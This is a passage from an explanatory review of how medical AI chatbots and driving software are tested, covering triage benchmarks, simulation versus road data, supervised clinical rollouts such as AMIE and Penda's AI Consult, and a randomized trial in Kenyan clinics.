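The probability of an emergency that justifies a referral depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad, a model should refer the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad. The original prompt didn't specify how bad each mistake was, so each model had to apply its own trade-off.

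On the test vignettes, ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. The other model families in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of other cases. Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals explains much of ChatGPT Health's failure to catch emergencies, but not all of it, since ChatGPT Health still caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would predict.

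This dispute is a fairly good argument for offline testing. The version of ChatGPT Health used in the original test is no longer publicly accessible, but the test vignettes are. Within months, two other teams had used them to find weaknesses in the first result.

### Revealing the patient's story in stages

In the re-test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that was conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Each test ended after one reply, so these questions were never answered. They call for tests with scripted patient answers, which they consider the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

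*CARE-Bench* partly resembles live use because it reveals each patient's information in up to three stages. At every stage, it scores whether the model asks for more information, advises self-care or monitoring, recommends non-urgent care, or recommends urgent care.

The right action can change as a patient says more. If the patient reports only feeling dizzy, the model should ask questions and add brief safety advice. If the patient then mentions weakness on one side of the body, the model should tell them to get emergency care. If they instead mention a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough.

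The benchmark has 500 cases with 1,059 scored stages, adapted from medical dialogues, online consultations and clinicians' follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 drafted the staged versions, and human reviewers checked the cases it flagged. Eleven models then answered 269 stages held back for testing, once with only the patient's words and once with an added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 also classified the answers.

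The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100. For each of the four actions, it combines how often the model was right when it chose that action with how often it chose the action when it should have, then averages the four results. Scores ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it.

The models' most common problem was failing to ask for more information. When that was the right action, they did it only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended non-urgent care instead. On the public part of the test, accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage, when the models had everything the patient would disclose. Part of that rise occurs because final stages seldom require asking for more information, which is the hardest kind of decision. Models got every stage of a case right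 only 34.9% of the time.

The scores also show trade-offs that a single accuracy figure would hide. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not need it. Gemini Pro made the second error in only 14.6% of those cases, but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

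CARE-Bench therefore measures, in eleven models, a weakness that the Oxford transcripts could only illustrate. But its next stage is the same whatever the model asks, so a useless question scores as well as a good one. The developers also capped answers at about 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of the answers given without the instruction. ChatGPT often puts its questions last, as in the paper's dizziness example, so the cap may have cut some off. Benchmarks of this kind also can't show whether a person would follow the advice, and failure to follow it accounted for at least half of the loss in Oxford.

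### Replaying a drive or simulating one

Driving researchers have an older version of the same problem. The easiest way to test driving software is to replay a recorded drive. The software plans what to do from the recorded camera images, and researchers measure how far its plan departs from what the human driver did. They call this open-loop testing, because the software's decisions don't affect the images it receives next. In closed-loop testing, the simulated car moves as the software directs, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

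Replay can mislead because the software's mistakes don't affect the images it receives next. Suppose the software steers slightly too far to the right. In a replay, the next image still comes from the human driver's car, in the center of the lane. On a road or in a closed-loop simulation, the car would now be a little off center, in a position that may be rare in the software's training data, and the next error could be larger.

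A score based on distance from the human driver's path may also be the same for swerving left and swerving right, even if there is a truck on the left and an empty lane on the right. Recorded drives are mostly uneventful, so a good average score can hide bad decisions at the few moments that matter. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a simple model with no vision could compete on a leaderboard of this kind.

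To measure how misleading replay scores are, the team tested 82 variants of driving models both on replay and in closed loop, using the CARLA simulator for the closed-loop test. They checked how well the replay scores predicted a driving score that combined progress along the route with penalties for infractions. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Two earlier measures designed for this purpose had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56. The team's own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model's predictions are unstable, reached 0.69, which still accounts for only about half of the variation in driving scores (0.69 squared is 0.48).

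Closed-loop tests vary in how much of the scene responds to the car. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark lets the software plan once, then carries out the plan for a few seconds while nothing reacts. Bench2Drive has traffic that reacts to the car, but it runs on CARLA, whose images come from a game engine. NVIDIA's AlpaSim produces realistic camera views from real recordings, but in the AlpaSim challenge, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car stops where the original car kept going, the driver behind will not brake for it.

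*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a compromise that takes less computing time than closed-loop simulation. It adds images rendered in advance from places the car might plausibly reach. Its scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results for 83 driving planners, but this compares one simulation with another, not with real driving.

### Do simulators agree with the road?

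The best direct comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) recreated 138 real events at intersections and 75 on curved roads in a simulator, using the same driving software. They compared the car's closest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the center of the lane. The correlation between simulator and road was above 0.9 for both measurements.

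The researchers then used the simulator to get more from the road data. They had 138 real intersection events and another 781 that they had run only in simulation. If the 138 looked easier in simulation than the 781, the real average was probably too favorable, and the method corrects for this. With *n* real events, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate can fall by up to ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

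For closest distance at intersections, using the simulator cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without it, the team would have needed 807 real events instead of 138 to get an equally precise estimate. The gain depends heavily on the correlation between simulator and reality. At a correlation of 0.5, the same formula would give a reduction of only about 21%. When the researchers tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulated data barely helped. A developer has to collect some real data to find out how strong the correlation is.

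A correlation above 0.9 is impressive, but part of it probably comes from the study's design. The simulator recreated real scenes, and a crowded intersection leaves little room between cars whether it is real or simulated. The study used one version of the driving software throughout, so it doesn't show that the simulator would correctly rank a new version against an old one. It also measured averages, whereas safety depends mostly on rare events. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rare events need separate validation.

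Other comparisons are less encouraging. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between driving simulation and reality. They cite evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly reproduce on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same system. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, while one with unrealistic hazards makes engineers look for faults that don't exist. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as what the sensors detected and how the car behaved. Realistic images are therefore weak evidence that a simulated car will crash when a real one would.

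Even physical tests can be very different from driving on a public road. To check their replay measure outside simulation, Aich and colleagues used small robot vehicles, including a modified radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. They leave tests of full-size cars in city traffic to future work.

### What the builders leave out

The main objection to offline testing is that a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. Nobody at the Toronto hospital would have written a test for the difference between JPEG and PNG files, and Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses was discovered on public roads.

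Software can vary the weather and the speed and position of everyone in a simulated scene, and search for combinations that cause a crash. This finds many cases that no engineer would have written down. But the search covers only the features that somebody chose to vary, and it can produce situations that would never occur.

The better reply is that developers can add live failures to the test afterwards. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 28 studies rebuilt scenes or behavior from real-world evidence, most often driving recordings and sometimes crash reports. Once developers have rebuilt a failure, they can test every later version of the software on it, and on variations where the pedestrian steps out sooner or the road is wet. Test writers could do the same in medicine. For example, the Oxford participant's failure to mention that a headache had come on suddenly would make a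 good first stage for a CARE-Bench case.

Rebuilding past failures as test scenes works well for preventing repeats, but somebody has to go through each failure first. The rebuilt scene also has to respond realistically when the new software acts differently from the old, which a simple replay can't do. And if developers train on the collection of scenes, a good score may show only that they have fixed the failures they already knew about.

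Failures can also be harder to detect in medicine than on the road. A crash leaves damage and sensor recordings, but bad advice from a chatbot may leave only a conversation that looks reasonable, and the developer may never learn that the patient ended up in the hospital. Someone has to follow up with users before that failure can be added to a benchmark.

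## The case for supervised release and measurement in use

Following up with users is easier when a system is released to a few people at a time, under supervision. Supporters of this approach think some faults appear only in routine use, so no test before release will find them all. They would start with a small group, have a person ready to step in, and decide in advance which results would stop the release and which would allow them to extend it to more people.

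OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, use the term "model-implementation gap" for the problem they hope to solve this way. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the distance between what a model can do and how people use it. A model might give good advice after the patient has left for the pharmacy, or give it to a clinician who has learned to ignore alerts. A more capable model would fix neither problem. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) goes further and states that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. The Penda study could not test that claim because it didn't compare models.

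Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of the argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write a system's behavior in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is what developers build around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and any human oversight. In their example, one clinic relays a model's first answer about a drug interaction, while another makes the same model ask about medications and allergies before answering. Testing M alone could not reveal this difference in behavior. The effect of S can also depend on M. In an experiment with three models, the same instruction to help users check an answer raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but did not improve another's.

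### A chatbot takes histories while a doctor watches

The AMIE study is a careful example of a first step. From April to November 2025, Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients typed their symptoms up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who was supposed to read the transcript beforehand. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues released the results in March 2026 as *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and *The Lancet* published a version in October.

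A physician watched each chat through a shared screen and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress about the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The team began with ten patients, then paused recruitment while hospital staff read the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working. The team then continued to 100 patients without making any changes.

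The physicians did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they corrected or added to some. In the March version, they commented on three. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The counts from the *Lancet* version are higher. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five chats with added clinical information, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six. A doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

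Even with zero stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/*n* when an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials. At that rate, one chat with each of the practice's roughly 40,000 patients would produce about 1,200 stops.

Ninety-eight of the patients also kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's records and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis in 56% of cases, one of its first three in 75%, and one of its first seven in 90%. These figures may be somewhat high because, in 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the treating doctor might have read AMIE's list before making it.

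Every patient in the study used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group to show whether the visits went better than they would have otherwise. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, ten doctors described building rapport faster with patients who had used AMIE. That gives some support to the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the researchers did not interview doctors about a matched group of patients who had not used it.

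Testing in the clinic revealed a weakness that simulation had missed. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which used simulated consultations, primary care doctors did not outperform AMIE in any area. In Boston, physicians who rated care plans without knowing who had written them found the doctors' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. Xing (2026), a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected that a later AMIE paper returned to simulated patients without addressing this result.

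Neither comparison was quite fair. The simulations limited the doctors to text chat, while the doctors in Boston could examine the patient, look up old records and read AMIE's transcript. The Boston results are still useful because they show how AMIE's plans compare with those of doctors working as they normally do.

Some other findings would also have been hard to get from actors. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest, and they rated it lower on trust than actors had in earlier studies. Two patients had to leave the study mid-chat because they raised topics it excluded, which were different from the complaint on their appointment. One wanted to talk about a pregnancy and the other about their mental health.

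### Penda's clinics in Nairobi

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2024, Penda's first language model tool gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. An internal review of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

Its replacement, AI Consult, runs in the background of every visit. When the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a color. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can open. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

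Penda found several problems only after release. As more clinicians used AI Consult at once, its replies became too slow, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. The tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Some clinicians wrote up their visits late, so a warning about a prescription could arrive after the patient had gone to collect it. Engineers could probably have found the slow replies with a load test, but they would have had trouble predicting the clinicians' note-taking habits.

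For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered nearly 40,000 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. AI Consult ran in silent mode for the second group so that Penda could count the warnings those clinicians would have received.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had AI Consult or that anyone was studying it. They scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error.

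| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction with AI Consult, main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also calculate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the raters' standards, nearly half of the treatment plans still contained an error with AI Consult.

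When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

The raters saw only the written record, which is a better reason for caution. A clinician who gets a warning about a missing detail may write down something they had already asked the patient about, which improves the record without changing the care. That could explain part of the improvement in patient histories, where the effect was largest.

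### Getting clinicians to respond to warnings

In the first month, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound. In March, managers and respected colleagues began coaching the clinicians, discussing real cases with them and telling each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the others.

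Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout with much of the improvement between the first month and the main period. That is plausible, but less well supported than the overall effect. Penda did not randomly assign the coaching, and the software became faster and the clinicians more experienced over the same weeks. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

The personal scores and coaching on warnings went to clinicians who had AI Consult, so the reductions of 16% and 13% measure the tool and the coaching together. A clinic that installed similar software and left its staff to get on with it might see results closer to those of the first month. (Nor did the study find a significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, and Penda has since started a randomized trial of patient outcomes.)

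### Reducing supervision in Utah

AMIE and AI Consult left the decisions to clinicians, but a pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, is meant to reduce the clinician's role in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and checks a weekly sample after that.

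The size of each stage limits which errors it can reveal. If a serious error occurs with probability *p* for each patient, the chance of at least one among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The full review of 500 patients would therefore almost certainly include an error that affects one patient in 100, but would probably miss an error that affects one in 1,000. A review of that size may be acceptable for acne creams, since a poor choice will seldom do lasting damage, but it would be too small for a drug that occasionally causes a fatal reaction.

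A rule for reducing supervision needs both a patient count and the number of errors that would delay the next stage or end the pilot. Somebody has to decide whether eight corrections by the physician in the first 100 prescriptions would be few enough to give patient 101 less protection, and it is easier to decide that honestly before the pilot starts.

### The same steps for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies reduce supervision in a similar order, although the medical counterparts are loose.

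| Step | What happens | Nearest medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A trained employee sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary | A physician watches each chat or approves each prescription |
| Driverless testing | Nobody is at the wheel, and any passengers are usually employees | A physician reviews decisions after the patient has received them |
| Limited public service | Members of the public ride within a fixed area | The system treats one condition from a short list of drugs, with spot checks |
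| Expansion | The company adds streets, cities, freeways or harder weather | The system takes on more conditions, drugs or clinics |

California has written some of these steps into its rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The steps can overlap in practice. Waymo began driverless tests near Phoenix in 2017, opened a public ride service with safety drivers there in 2018, and offered driverless rides to the general public in 2020.

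Removing the safety driver removes the person who could brake. Remote staff still assist the car, but they can make mistakes too. After a physician approves a bad prescription, there may be hours or days to call the patient, whereas a remote worker who notices a cyclist too late has no time to correct the error. A company therefore needs stronger evidence before removing the safety driver than a clinic does before reducing supervision of acne cream prescriptions.

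### What a clinician's rating measures

Once supervision is light, a developer needs another way to notice bad answers, and the easiest is to ask users. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model inside the patient record system of an academic medical center, where clinicians could give each answer a thumbs up or down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the system logged 74,729 interactions, and clinicians rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests, the researchers had 878 ratings.

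A statistical model trained on the earlier ratings predicts, before the answer appears, whether the clinician will reject it. The model was retrained each week and tested on four and a half months of new ratings. With only the text of the question, its AUROC was 0.62, where 0.5 would be random guessing. Adding the clinician's job, their department and which of two language models was answering raised it to 0.72.

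A hospital could use such predictions to withhold doubtful answers or attach warnings to them. On the strictest setting, the model flagged 25 queries, and clinicians had rejected the answers to 22 of them. It missed the other 146 of the 168 rejections. On the most sensitive setting, it caught 167 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 accepted answers. Almost every answer would then carry a warning, and Penda's experience suggests that clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings.

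Clinicians' acceptance of an answer is an imperfect measure of its correctness. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker. The nurse practitioners may have wanted only a general summary and received a good one, or they may have overlooked similar mistakes. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. Clinicians may also reject a correct answer because it is badly organized or leaves out something they wanted.

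The few people who give ratings may not be typical either. Resident physicians used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more readily. Unell and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians with strong reactions may be overrepresented. The ratings are better for finding answers to review than for estimating how many answers are wrong.

### When the supervisor leaves

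Supervision makes a live test safer, but it also changes what the test measures. Patients using AMIE knew a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think may have improved the results, partly by discouraging people from confronting the chatbot with claims they had found online. The same doctor spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study therefore could not show how safe the approach would be without that oversight. The researchers agree that the study does not yet support autonomous use.

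In the notation of Vishwarupe and colleagues, removing the supervisor changes C, so B may change too, even if the model stays the same. (In Boston, M changed as well. Halfway through the study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were taking too long.)

A supervisor's interventions are also difficult to interpret. When a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so engineers have to estimate it in a simulator. In a 2020 report on its driving around Phoenix, most of it with safety drivers, Waymo listed 18 collisions and minor contacts that had happened and 29 that were simulations of what might have followed if the safety driver had not taken over. Supervised release therefore still has some of the weaknesses of simulation.

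Supervisors also don't stay equally alert forever. AMIE's supervisors said that the chats needed little intervention and that they mostly observed. Seven physicians could probably stay attentive through 100 such conversations, but 10,000 would be harder, for much the same reason that supervising a partly automated car is tiring. A long run without interventions can mean that the system is safe or that the supervisor has stopped noticing its mistakes. An operator could check by occasionally inserting a known error to see whether anyone catches it.

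The best answer to these objections is to treat each reduction in supervision as a new test, starting again with a small group. The first patients or passengers still lose the old protection, but fewer people are at risk if the supervisor was preventing more harm than anyone realized.

### Whose goals the numbers follow

The organization that releases a system usually also chooses what to measure, and it may choose measures that show the results it wants. Penda's main measure in the rollout was the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning from AI Consult. This is useful to a manager who wants clinicians to respond to the tool, but patients benefit only if the warnings are right.

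Penda checked whether AI Consult's colors matched the errors that independent physicians found. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The color was clearly informative, but a third of the treatment plans that AI Consult had passed still contained an error. For tests, error rates did not differ significantly by color (29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green), so a clinician who worked hard to turn that warning green might have improved their score without making fewer errors.

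OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it paid for the study, took part in the analysis and supplied the model. The blinded ratings protect well against bias from that interest. When two OpenAI models graded the records in place of the physicians, their grades showed 21.5% and 19.1% fewer treatment errors, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. The models may have graded more consistently, but their grades may also have been biased toward the kind of advice another OpenAI model gives. A company that monitored its product only with its own models would have reported a larger effect than the physicians found.

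### People who did not agree to take part

Patients in the AMIE study signed a consent form, and could decline without affecting their care. Penda's patients had less choice. The ethics committee required no consent specific to the study, because AI Consult was already part of Penda's planned rollout and the researchers used routine records. The analysis excluded patients who did not sign Penda's general consent form, but they could apparently still see a clinician using the tool. Using AI without specific consent is easier to defend when the software gives a clinician a second opinion than it would be if the software prescribed.

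The problem is greater on the road because pedestrians, unlike passengers who choose to ride in a robotaxi, can't opt out of sharing the street with it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

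Companies can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so public authorities have to decide on pedestrians' behalf how much risk is acceptable. That is a reason to give someone outside the company the power to stop a release and the crash data needed to decide when to use it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

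## Do better clinical decisions lead to better patient outcomes?

In Penda's earlier study, Korom and colleagues found fewer errors in the records of clinicians who had AI Consult, but they could not show that patients recovered any better. That matters less if good decisions reliably help patients, because a developer can then measure process outcomes, such as how often clinicians record an appropriate diagnosis. A benchmark that predicts those decisions might even be enough. If the link between decisions and recovery is weak, a tool could improve clinicians' records without making patients healthier, and only a trial that follows patients could show a benefit.

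Process outcomes are attractive because errors are common and serious harm is rare. Independent physicians had found treatment errors in more than half of Penda's visits without AI, so a difference of a few percentage points was clear in a sample of under 6,000 visits. The same sample would contain very few deaths. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the language model and measures that matter more to patients, such as mortality, which many other things also affect. Random assignment accounts for those other influences, but it doesn't solve the problem that deaths are rare.

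### A randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. The cluster-randomized trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in and around Nairobi between April 22 and July 16, 2025. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult and 51 to use it without, so each patient's group depended on which clinician they saw.

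AI Consult still ran on GPT-4o and worked as it had in the earlier study, but the researchers added no incentives to follow its advice. Patients knew that the clinics were testing an AI tool, but not whether their own clinician had it.

The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians then reviewed each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

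This definition puts a lingering cough in the same category as a death. It could also count careful practice as failure. For example, a warning from AI Consult might lead a clinician to tell a parent to come back if the fever persists. The parent is then more likely to return, and the return visit may count against the AI.

The researchers analyzed 9,347 patients after leaving out those who withdrew, could not be reached or saw more than one clinician. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

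### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages show slightly more failures with AI, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted ratio suggests that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. Both ratios are based on the same 196 failures. Press readers could have come away with either impression, because the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the two raw percentages, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

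Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that patients were spread unevenly between the groups. The trial randomized clinicians, and some clinics ended up with most of their patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 patients saw a clinician with AI and 585 saw one without, and at Kawangware the numbers were 329 and 24.

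An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and AI reduces failures by a quarter in both.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

AI appears to increase failures overall because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic where failures were more common anyway. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids it by allowing each clinic its own underlying failure rate.

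The analysis also accounts for differences between clinicians. A busy clinician who sees many difficult cases can add a lot of failures to one group's raw total. The statistical model attributes part of that excess to the clinician, so any one clinician has less influence on the result.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it deserves less confidence because the adjustment changed the direction of the result. Failure counts for each clinic and clinician would show whether the uneven spread accounts for the whole change. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, clinicians' experience and the time of the visit moved the ratio only slightly further, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

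The researchers also report that the estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average for all of them. That is sensible when a clinic has only a few failures, but it also makes the clinics look more alike.

### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

The difference was not significant, but the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is consistent with AI cutting the odds of treatment failure by 45% or raising them by 8%. The estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The statement in the paper's abstract that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong.

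The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They attribute its limited precision to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate without AI was 2.0%, just as they had assumed. Their optimistic assumption was that AI would halve that rate. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, if AI truly reduced the odds of failure by 23%, only about one in three trials like this would produce a significant result.

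The earlier study found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, they would drop from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000 patients, and a trial with this precision would detect that change only about one time in eight. This estimate is crude, since AI Consult may be better or worse at catching the errors that harm patients. But even if AI Consult does reduce errors and help patients by about this much, the trial would probably not detect the benefit.

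The same caution applies to safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to the hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. These results are reassuring about common serious harms, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out rare ones.

### Better notes and unheeded warnings

The process outcomes were much clearer. Physicians on the expert panel rated the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The odds of a better rating were higher in the AI group for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the note (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27).

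The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red warning. It judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and did not follow it in 23.2%.

The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' responses (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. More typically, the clinician probably changed one part of the plan and left another part as it was.

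Measures closer to treatment improved less than the ratings did. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adult patients, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. This difference was not statistically significant, nor were those in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions and the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could easily have missed a real improvement, but most of the estimated differences were not improvements.

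Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so the researchers think those using the AI may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

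### When the reviewer has met the patient

A physician who rates a written record can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

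The study included 660 patients, and the main ratings cover about 450 of them. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

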